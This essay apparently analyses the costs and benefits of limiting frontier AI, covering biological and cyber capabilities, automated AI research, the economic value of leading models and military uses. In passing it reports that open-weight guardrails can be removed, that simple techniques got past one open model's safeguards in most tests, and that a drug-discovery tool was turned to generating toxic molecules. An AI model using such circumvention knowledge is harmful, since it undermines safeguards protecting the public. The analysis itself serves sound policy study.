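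Refusals work only while the developer controls the model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its guardrails. Filtering the training data gives more lasting protection. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues kept text about biological threats out of a fairly small language model's training data and saw no loss in its unrelated abilities. The model resisted relearning the missing material even after further training on 300 million tokens of it. However, it could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, and a much larger model might work out more of what it had never read.

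Dangerous capabilities are harder to separate from useful ones in specialised scientific tools. Anderljung and Hazell describe a 2021 experiment in which two researchers took a drug-discovery program that normally avoids toxic molecules and made it look for them. Running on a six-year-old laptop, it produced more than 40,000 candidates in a few hours. This example involves chemicals rather than germs, but the difficulty is general. A program that steers new medicines away from toxicity has to be able to predict toxicity, so removing the dangerous knowledge would make it useless for its intended purpose. The program also used too little compute for any plausible threshold to cover it.

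Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such tools only over the internet, blocking the most toxic results, logging who asked for what, and setting up an approval process for researchers who work on antidotes. They think controls on physical supplies probably matter even more. A design is useless to an attacker who cannot make the chemical, and companies that synthesise chemicals to order can screen their customers.

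A clumsy filter could still do a lot of damage to science. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledge help from language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools like AlphaFold. Very little of that work comes close to weapons. A careful filter would affect a small number of virologists and toxicologists, whom a developer could vet and admit. So for biology, at least, the narrow proposal's third premise, that most of the benefit lies outside the restricted part, looks sound.

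### Software flaws

Harmful and legitimate uses are much harder to separate when a model finds flaws in software, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it. An attacker and a company's own security staff may ask the same question about the same network, and the model usually can't tell them apart. A model that writes secure code also has to recognise insecure code. Restricting harmful uses can therefore hinder legitimate work. For example, the new filter on Anthropic's Fable 5 refuses harmless programming requests more often.

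The defensive uses are already large. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, recount that Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The Chinese company Zhipu reported that its open-weight model GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws, some of them about 40 years old, in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

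Building a working attack is a little more distinctive than finding a flaw, since most programmers never do it. But security researchers do, often to prove to a sceptical software maker that a flaw is serious. A developer that blocked this step would lose fewer customers than one that blocked the whole subject, but those customers would include some of the people who keep software safe. Developers have mostly responded by restricting who gets the ability, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This gives defenders a head start, whose value depends on how long it lasts.

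### How long the head start lasts

The best closed models' lead over open-weight models in cyber capability lasts about half a year. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, finds that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, had measured a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show whether the gap is now growing or shrinking. The lag in general ability is shorter, averaging four months in the first part of 2026 on Epoch AI's index.

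A lag measured in months can understate the gap in capability when the leading models are improving quickly. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. But Anthropic's researchers judged GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building attacks, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time and never got past Claude's. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, which develops GLM, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests.

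A rule that covers only the leading American developers can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but can't prevent it. If the United States had forbidden those developers in April 2026 to sell any model that could build attacks unaided, their customers could have had the ability by the autumn from a Chinese model with weaker safeguards, while the American companies were still waiting for permission. Current American policy has the same gap, because the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk cover certain closed frontier models and reportedly no open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

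A rule based on a model's capability, regardless of who developed it, would also cover the slower companies' models as they crossed the threshold. But a national government can enforce such a rule only on companies within its jurisdiction.

Half a year may be enough time if defenders use it well. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web replies that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

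It is too early to say how much harm the spread of these models has done. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos seemed to support him, since American adults were no more likely to report a cyber incident in September than in June. But the polls ended before the rush of critical flaws and reported hacks that people in the industry called Black October, so they can't settle the question. Lambert largely stands by his view that open models speed up existing kinds of harm rather than create a new kind, but he says he is nervous about it and that "fine" may have been the wrong word.

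### Automated AI research

Of the three capabilities, AI research is the hardest to separate from general ability, because it hardly exists as a distinct skill. It is also the one Forethought fears most as a route to losing control of AI. OpenAI sorts the work its researchers give to AI agents into planning, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. At the start of 2026, the largest share of this work was writing ordinary code for experiments and infrastructure. A model that can do long programming jobs for a bank can do many of the same jobs for an AI laboratory, so there is no body of dangerous text for a developer to filter out of the training data. Training the model to refuse doesn't help either, because the concern is that the developer itself will use the model for AI research.

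Developers want this ability very much. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it argues that such a system could also work on safety and on defences against dangerous AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, on the same September weekend that the company described its progress, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

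The best outside estimate of how much AI already contributes to AI development is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and studying internal data, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

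If both central guesses are right, Anthropic is advancing at twice the old rate, and without AI's help it would advance at only about 1.2 times the old rate. A rule that took that help away would therefore slow the company by roughly two-fifths. Restricting any other dangerous capability would hurt a developer less directly.

The estimate is uncertain. METR got a figure of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and it doesn't know how well gains on well-specified tasks carry over to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its release could speed up competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

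OpenAI's figures suggest the same. According to the November edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents in October completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Results varied widely by type of task, and agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the jobs that involved writing code for inference (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth by the time of the November report. The dangerous ability is arriving in parts, each useful as soon as it works, though people still choose what to work on, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

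That makes a threshold very hard to apply, as Anthropic's experience with its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research shows. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but still short of twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

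METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra then wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold as well (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, and based this on what it expected of future models rather than what it had seen in current ones.

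This can happen without Anthropic acting in bad faith. Nobody can measure the speed of research to two decimal places, and the company that holds the evidence would also face the consequences of crossing the line. A regulator would need much better access than the public has now, but even METR, which had unusually good access, ended up with a range from 1.3 to 3.

### Restricting abilities or restricting uses

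An alternative is to regulate how people use models rather than the models themselves. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) compare a heavy pickup truck that a careful driver takes slowly through town with a small car that a teenager drives at 90 miles an hour. The small car is more dangerous, and the law addresses this with speed limits that apply to both vehicles. Likewise, a modest model that gives bad medical advice may do more harm than a huge one in a research laboratory. Frazier and Reddie would look at a model's training data and intended use, and use compute at most to trigger closer scrutiny.

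The best argument for responding to misuse instead of restricting capabilities is that people who step in later know more. A police officer who finds stolen files knows what the thief did, while a developer that reads a question about network security can only guess what the user will do with the answer. Most criminal law punishes harm instead of removing every tool that could cause it. Restricting capabilities also keeps frontier models from academics who could find their faults.

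But besides setting speed limits, road law requires a special licence to drive the heaviest lorries and bans some vehicles from public roads. Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on capabilities are justified when later measures would not work well enough, when the harm would be very large, or when a restriction would barely affect good uses. Biological weapons fit this description well, because an arrest after an epidemic has started would do little to limit the harm. Frazier and Reddie mostly have in mind risks that fit it badly, such as bias and unreliable answers, so part of the disagreement is about which harms matter most.

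Anderljung and Hazell also offer a formula for comparing the harm that a restriction prevents with the value that it destroys:

benefit-to-cost ratio = (misuses ÷ uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ value per use) × (share of misuses affected ÷ share of uses affected) × (effect on each misuse ÷ effect on each use)

A result above 1 favours the restriction. Suppose there is one misuse for every 100,000 ordinary uses, and each misuse does as much harm as 10,000 ordinary uses do good. A filter that blocks 90 per cent of misuses and 1 per cent of ordinary uses scores 9. If it has to block 30 per cent of ordinary uses to stop the same misuses, as might happen with programming, it scores 0.3. A ban on the whole model blocks everything and scores 0.1. Under this formula, a ban makes sense only if the model does more harm than good overall, which is much harder to show than a dangerous ability.

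If nine out of ten people whom the good filter stops can switch to a downloaded open-weight model, the filter's score falls from 9 to 0.9. For the worst dangers, though, a single misuse might outweigh every ordinary use. Nobody knows how likely that misuse is, so in those cases the formula is mostly useful for identifying what people disagree about.

The case for restricting the ability itself is good in biology, and data filtering makes this practical even for open-weight models. For finding software flaws, temporarily restricting who may use the ability seems better than removing it, provided that defenders use the time to make repairs. Neither method suits automated AI research, because the developer can't remove the ability without making its product much less useful, and it would always be on its own list of trusted users. A limit on automated research would have to apply to what companies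 do inside their own laboratories, as would the speed limit on self-improvement that Amodei has proposed. Inspectors would then have to judge whether an agent fixing a bug was doing routine maintenance or helping to build its successor.

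## How much of AI's economic value depends on the frontier

The third premise of the narrow proposal is that most of AI's benefit lies outside the part a limit would restrict. Four kinds of data bear on this: how much people use each model, what they pay, how much computing power the leading developers use, and how much growth investors expect. The evidence is mixed. Cheap models account for most usage, but frontier companies get most of the money, and their investors are paying largely for expected future revenue.

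None of these directly measures benefit. A student who learns algebra from a free chatbot adds nothing to the spending figures, while a company that buys an expensive agent and gets no use from it adds a lot.

### Most of the volume is cheap

OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to about 400 models. Model providers charge by the token, usually less for the text a customer sends (input) than for the text the model produces (output). Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, collected OpenRouter's daily figures for about six weeks from early August 2026. About 80 per cent of the tokens went to models with an input price below $1 per million tokens, and 3.3 per cent to models priced at $5 or more.

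When Selland sorted the same traffic by output price, the cheap share fell to 57 per cent and the expensive share rose to 10.5 per cent. Output adds more to the bill because models that reason at length produce several times as many tokens as the customer sent. A small share of volume can also bring in a lot of money. If the cheap tokens cost 30 cents per million on average and the expensive ones $5, the expensive 3.3 per cent would bring in about two-thirds as much as the cheap 80 per cent.

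Price is also a poor guide to which models are at the frontier. On 18 August one company cut a model's price from $5 to $2.50, and four days later to $2. The cuts moved 1.64 trillion tokens a week out of the expensive group, although customers were still using the same model. When Selland counted the model at its old price, he found that use of the expensive group had risen by 2 per cent, though he had at first thought that demand for it was collapsing. Total volume rose by 68 per cent, so nearly all the growth was in cheaper models.

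Selland was testing the business theorist Clayton Christensen's idea that a market leader becomes vulnerable when it supplies more performance than most customers can use. Selland thinks his data can't show whether this has happened in AI, because they record which models people chose, not which they needed. Some companies buy the best model to be safe when a cheaper one would do. His figures also leave out people who use ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from a developer, and OpenRouter probably attracts customers who like to compare prices.

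Vercel, an American web-hosting company, runs a similar service. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that four Chinese developers of open-weight models accounted for 29 per cent of its tokens in June 2026, up from 11 per cent for open-weight models in April. DeepSeek had 22.6 per cent. Another of the four, Z.ai (the international name of Zhipu), released GLM-5.2 that month at about a fifth of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the model's daily volume grew about fiftyfold in two weeks. Roughly one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was using an open-weight model in production, though the models counted include a few American ones, such as Google's Gemma. Vercel doesn't separate its customers by country.

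### Most of the money goes to the leading companies

The Chinese developers supplied 29 per cent of tokens but received just under 4 per cent of spending, so their tokens cost about a tenth as much as other developers' tokens. Four American frontier companies received 95 per cent of spending.

| Developer, June 2026 | Share of tokens on Vercel | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32% | 61% |
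| OpenAI | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| Four Chinese open-weight developers | 29% | Just under 4% |

Anthropic's share of spending had been 65 per cent in May. Vercel calculates spending from list prices, so its figures leave out any discounts that large customers negotiate. Its customers build software, so they may favour Anthropic's coding models more than other AI users do.

Vercel's explanation is that customers pay more when mistakes are more serious, but its figures only partly support this. In June, back-office agents, which do jobs such as processing a company's paperwork, accounted for 5 per cent of tokens and 14 per cent of spending. But in April, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, the same category accounted for 15 per cent of tokens and 6 per cent of spending, so its tokens were cheaper than average. A few large customers may have changed what they were doing. In both months,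 though, a token in a business application cost about twice as much as one in a consumer application.

Business customers have also been turning to stronger models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) examines companies that pay for ChatGPT. Between 20 April and 22 November 2026, weekly requests to OpenAI's large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while all requests rose 1.4-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). The large models' share of requests therefore rose 2.5-fold, so it must have been at most 40 per cent at the start.

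OpenAI sells these models, studied only its own customers, and released three new model families during the period. Its researchers also checked whether departments moved to the large models faster when a new model had improved more at their kind of work. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, which would account for about 12% of the variation between them. With so few departments, it could easily be chance. Customers clearly moved to stronger models, but it is less clear why.

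### Leading companies also sell ordinary models

Some of the money paid to frontier companies is for models that are not at the frontier. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell small, cheap models alongside their best ones, and Google's large share of Vercel's volume in April came mainly from one of these, Gemini Flash. Customers can also be slow to switch to newer models. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on the company's monitoring software, reports that GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests it examined for March 2026, almost two years after OpenAI released it.

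Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as showing that more than 80 per cent of its current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. If that is typical of the leading companies, a rule that delayed each new model by half a year would affect the products that bring in most of their revenue.

Revenue from a new model does not necessarily depend on the frontier, since companies update their cheaper models too. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model from Anthropic, took most of the Sonnet traffic on Vercel within its first full month, even though earlier versions were still available. Customers can switch in a few minutes, so it makes sense to do so even for a slight improvement. Most of them would presumably have kept paying for the earlier version if nothing better had come out.

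The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 was an accidental test of how much of AI's economic value depends on the frontier. In its first four days, Fable 5 drew 22 requests on Vercel for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, and it was then unavailable for the rest of the month. Vercel's total volume still rose by 29 per cent in June, and spending rose by 27 per cent. Anthropic's share of spending returned to its April level. Customers evidently found the next-best model good enough for 18 days, but they might not have for a year, and they might have left Anthropic if its competitors had been free to sell something much better.

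How much an AI developer's revenue depends on having the best model is disputed. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, argues that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, but that switching remains costly because companies have built Anthropic's coding tool deep into their software and compliance procedures. Vercel describes switching between developers as little more than changing a setting, and its largest customers each use about 35 models. However, Vercel sells a product that makes switching easy, so it attracts customers who want to switch. A bank with two years of approvals behind its choice of model would probably find switching harder, as PitchBook describes.

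Some evidence from the third quarter of 2026 favours Vercel. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140 per cent to about 47 per cent, while OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this largely to the models, because users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI had also cut its prices aggressively, and business may be slower in summer. Even at that slower rate, Anthropic's revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

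### How much computing power the frontier uses

Computing power is another indicator of the frontier's share of AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 10 to 15 per cent of what was in operation.

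Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which can be used to estimate its number of chips, but the figures for Google and Meta rest partly on guesses about how each divides its chips between its frontier laboratory and everything else. Nobody knows exactly how many of the chips sold by then were already running. The world total in use was between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents, depending on the delay between sale and use.

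Much of the other half runs the systems that choose advertisements and posts on Instagram, and models for images, biology and robotics, rather than chatbots a year behind the frontier. The split therefore doesn't show that the frontier is a minor part of AI. A limit on frontier training would not affect these other systems, which is a point in its favour, but they can't do the work of a coding agent. The frontier laboratories' own share also includes the chips that serve their older and smaller models.

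The share is also changing quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's grew threefold. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that together start with a fifth of the total and keep growing at those rates would have two-fifths after two and a half years and about four-fifths after five. Chips were already scarce in 2026, and rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent that year when Epoch AI published its estimates in May. A limit on training would therefore have one economic benefit, since some of the chips it freed could serve customers who want more of the existing models.

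### How quickly the frontier becomes cheap

Buyers who can wait pay much less for the same performance. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. Work that costs $1,000 today would cost $20 in a year at the median rate and about $110 at the slowest.

GLM-5.2 gives a rough check on how fast prices fall. In British government tests of cyber ability, it was four to seven months behind the best closed models, and it cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8. If the closed models it had caught up with were priced like Opus 4.8, waiting about half a year cut the price fivefold. Prices that fall ninefold a year would fall about threefold in that time, and prices that fall 50-fold a year would fall about sevenfold.

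Cheaper chips explain little of the fall in the price of a given level of AI ability. Epoch AI estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows by about 30 per cent a year, which lowers the cost of the same computation by less than a quarter. Most of the fall must come from smaller models that match older large ones, more efficient ways of running models, and price competition. Developers often distil the smaller models from larger ones, so the supply of cheap, capable models depends partly on the frontier.

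Customers' total bills have not fallen in the same way, because falling prices have mostly led people to give models longer jobs. A model that reasons for longer uses more tokens on each job, and an agent that searches files and runs programs uses more still. On Vercel in April 2026, requests that ended with the model calling an outside tool made up 22 per cent of requests but 59 per cent of tokens, so on average each used about five times as many tokens as an ordinary request.

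Because prices fall, the volume figures also understate how much the frontier matters over several years. The cheap models that handled most of OpenRouter's traffic in September 2026 could do things that only frontier models could do a year or two earlier.

### What investors are paying for

The leading AI companies have increased their revenue faster than almost any companies before them. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is their recent revenue scaled up to a full year, tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. That was more than half of the whole industry's revenue, which was approaching $200 billion a year.

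The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue for the quarter to September at $10 billion, nearly three times that of a year before, and Anthropic's at about $17 billion. Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion by November, though in the filing that gave this figure Anthropic also warned that growth might slow sharply. The two companies' figures are not quite comparable because, when a customer buys through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives.

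In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 31 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Anthropic hoped to list its shares at $1.4 trillion, about 17 times its run rate. Investors would be unlikely to pay that much for companies whose sales they expected to stay flat. By this measure, most of the companies' value comes from expected growth, which a limit at the frontier would damage even if every current product stayed on sale.

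Future revenue could come from better models, which You and Bye call "progress", from more customers for the existing ones, which they call "diffusion", or from both. A limit at the frontier would slow progress but leave companies free to keep finding customers.

So far, AI companies' revenue has tended to grow fastest after a model could do something new. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, and its run rate passed $1 billion in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth slowed to threefold the following year. It sped up again when coding agents became good enough for serious work, around when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's run rate then went from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. New abilities seem to create a market that companies then take a year or more to fill.

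Once a market is open, growth can continue for some time without better models. Sacra, an investment research site, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 per cent, which normally means that customers from a year earlier are now spending nine times as much. Some gave more employees access to Anthropic's models, some gave the models longer tasks, and some used them for tasks that no model could have done a year earlier. Customers' bills don't show how much of the increase came from each of these.

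Revenue growth therefore overstates the part due to better models. It also includes sales that one company takes from another, which create little new value. If customers pay for AI with money they used to spend on other software or on staff, the benefit is only the saving. A company that spends more on tokens without getting more done has gained nothing. But customers usually pay less than a product is worth to them, and many people use chatbots for free. So revenue may understate AI's total value and still exaggerate how much of the growth in that value comes from the frontier.

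Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that developers increasingly compete on cost, reliability and usefulness. If so, a growing part of the benefit may come from work that a limit would not affect, such as connecting a model to a hospital's records or making it fail less often. But a model that fails less often is also more capable, so a rule based on capability might cover it.

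### What a six-month delay would cost

These growth rates make it possible to estimate roughly what a pace limit would cost. Suppose a limit pushes everything back by six months, so that AI's value at any time is what it would otherwise have been half a year earlier. If value grows by the same factor every year, the loss is:

share forgone = 1 − 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(delay in years)

If AI's annual value triples every year, a six-month delay leaves it 1 − 1 ÷ √3, or about 42 per cent, lower than it would have been. An industry worth $200 billion a year would have grown to about $346 billion a year in those six months, so standing still would leave it $146 billion a year short. At 30 per cent annual growth, which is closer to that of a successful mature technology company, the same delay leaves it only about 12 per cent lower.

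Both figures assume that the delay stops all growth for six months, but customers would keep adopting existing models during that time. Suppose better models and wider adoption contribute equally to threefold annual growth. Each then multiplies value by √3, or about 1.73, a year. If the delay stops only the growth from better models, the loss is about 24 per cent.

| Yearly growth that the delay stops | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
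|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 24% | 42% | 67% |
| 1.73 times | 13% | 24% | 42% |
| 1.3 times | 6% | 12% | 23% |

The equal split is an assumption. If each new ability opens a market that takes years to fill, delaying the ability also delays its adoption, and the loss moves towards the top row. If most growth in the next few years would come from companies learning to use what they already have, the middle row is too high.

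Growth this fast probably won't last, which would limit the total loss. You and Bye calculate that if frontier AI went on tripling its revenue every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't offer this as a forecast, and they leave open whether growth will slow before then or AI will reshape the whole economy. Once growth stops, being six months behind costs nothing more. If AI's yearly value eventually levels off, the total that a one-time delay forgoes is simple to calculate:

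total forgone = length of delay × (final yearly value − present yearly value)

If AI's economic value rises from $200 billion a year to $2 trillion a year and stays there, delaying the whole path by six months costs $900 billion, which is half a year of the $1.8 trillion increase. The speed of the rise doesn't change this figure. It is a little less than the industry was on course to spend on chips and data centres in 2026. A supporter of delay could defend this large cost if the extra time reduced the chance of a catastrophe even slightly.

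A rule that permanently halved the speed of progress would cost more than a one-time delay, because models would fall another six months behind every year. After four years they would be two years behind. Proposals for pace limits don't always make clear which of the two they mean.

### What a fixed ceiling would cost

A fixed ceiling at the level of today's best models would cause no economic loss on its first day, because everyone could keep what they already use, and more companies could adopt it. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving immediately. They also suggest that if combined revenue passed $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even without further progress. Aguirre's claim that humanity would lose little by stopping therefore has some support, at least for the first few years.

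The losses come later and keep growing. This again assumes that better models account for half of the growth and that the ceiling removes only that half.

| Years after the ceiling | Share forgone if value would have tripled yearly | Share forgone if value would have grown 30% yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 12% |
| 2 | 67% | 23% |
| 3 | 81% | 33% |
| 5 | 94% | 48% |

The five-year figures are only illustrative, especially those in the middle column, because growth would probably have slowed by then. Better training methods would also recover some of the loss under a compute ceiling. But under almost any assumption about growth, a ceiling that lasts for years costs much more than a short delay does. The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would cost even more, because it would prevent developers from training new models even well below today's frontier.

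The cost of such a ceiling would have depended heavily on when it was imposed. If governments had frozen models just before Opus 4.5 in late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic would have started 2026 with a combined run rate of about $30 billion and some room to grow, but they would have missed at least part of the $75 billion they added by August. If the freeze had come a few months later, they would have kept the coding agents but lost whatever comes next, and nobody can yet estimate what that will be worth.

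A ceiling would probably hurt the leading companies more than their customers. Once the leaders could no longer improve their models, other developers would catch up and sell the same ability for much less, as Chinese developers already do with slightly older abilities. Spending on AI might then fall while people got as much use from it as before. Frontier companies would lose most of the premium that gives them 95 per cent of the spending on Vercel, but they would still have to pay for the computing power they have committed to buy. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, about ten times its run rate in November.

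## How much military power depends on the frontier

Armed forces use AI for jobs as different as steering a drone and breaking a code. Some of these jobs need only a small model of a kind that has existed for years. For others, a model a few months ahead of the enemy's could be a great advantage. A limit on the frontier would therefore weaken some kinds of military power much more than others.

### Drones and other weapons

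When jamming cuts a drone's radio link, the drone has to recognise its target in the camera picture and steer itself for the last part of the flight. A small image-recognition model can do this on a computer the size of a bank card. Such a model may have about 7 million parameters, compared with hundreds of billions in a leading language model. A frontier model would be no use on board, because it needs several powerful chips and a lot of electricity. Running it in a distant data centre would require the radio link that the enemy is jamming.

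Training the small model takes very little compute. The model uses about 16 billion operations to process one picture, and about three times as many when developers also update its weights. Training it on 100,000 pictures, 300 times each, takes about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. That is about one seven-thousandth of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which even the strict MIRI draft treaty would start to require permission.

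The military gain can still be large. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that automatic guidance could raise the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Drone makers benefit indirectly from frontier models, which can write and test their software. Directing hundreds of drones in plain language would probably also require a more general model on the ground. But an army limited to today's models would keep most of the benefits AI has brought to its drones so far.

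### Surveillance and targeting

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the debate about AI and weapons has concentrated on the wrong uses. Policymakers worry that a future model will help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, while armies are already using AI to watch people and choose targets. When the paper was written, almost no model had reached the compute threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, so the order exempted the models that armies were adapting.

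Khlaaf and colleagues are mainly concerned about personal data. Developers train commercial models on information about ordinary people, collected from the internet or bought from brokers, and the same information can help an army identify and follow someone. Outsiders can extract some of it by asking a model the right questions, even without its weights. The researchers would keep personal data out of commercial models and perhaps separate military AI from commercial models altogether.

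Their evidence that general commercial models already matter for targeting is weaker than their argument about thresholds. Several of their examples are sales pitches, such as a proposal to use DALL-E's pictures to help military computers recognise things on a battlefield. Gospel and Lavender, the Israeli systems they link to many civilian deaths in Gaza, are not large general models. But those two systems support the broader point that an army can automate much of its targeting with systems far from the frontier.

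An American example supports the same conclusion. Maven, a targeting system, relied mainly on image recognition. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that it let an army corps use about 20 people for the kind of targeting work that had taken about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had spent years adapting its procedures to the software, which probably mattered as much as the quality of the models.

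Newer models tend to make fewer mistakes, so armies may still want them for this work. But they may not make civilians safer, because a faster system also lets an army strike more targets with less checking of each.

### Planning and intelligence analysis

Much of the work in a military headquarters is office work that general language models do well, such as translating intercepted messages, summarising reports, comparing plans and writing orders. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that began with Google's Gemini and was meant for all of its roughly three million staff.

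In February 2026, Amodei said that the Pentagon and other agencies were using Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, simulations, operational planning and cyber operations. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that American forces had used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but Claude's role is not publicly known.

It is unclear how much of this needs the best model. A year-old model can summarise a report well. A stronger one should be better at finding contradictions across thousands of documents, but no public study shows how much a new model improves a headquarters' planning. The money involved is also small so far, with the four contracts together worth less than a thousandth of one year's American defence budget.

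Pentagon policy nevertheless treats the frontier as essential. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a main criterion when buying AI. A pace limit would not break that rule, because it would delay the release itself. But a department that wants each new model within a month is unlikely to see a six-month delay as trivial, unless its rivals have to wait too.

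### The dispute over permitted uses

The same strategy called for contracts that let the Pentagon use AI for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because he thought current models were too unreliable to choose targets without a human. Talks failed, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the company says has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

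The government relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the first ruling came on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not use the dispute to bar its contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

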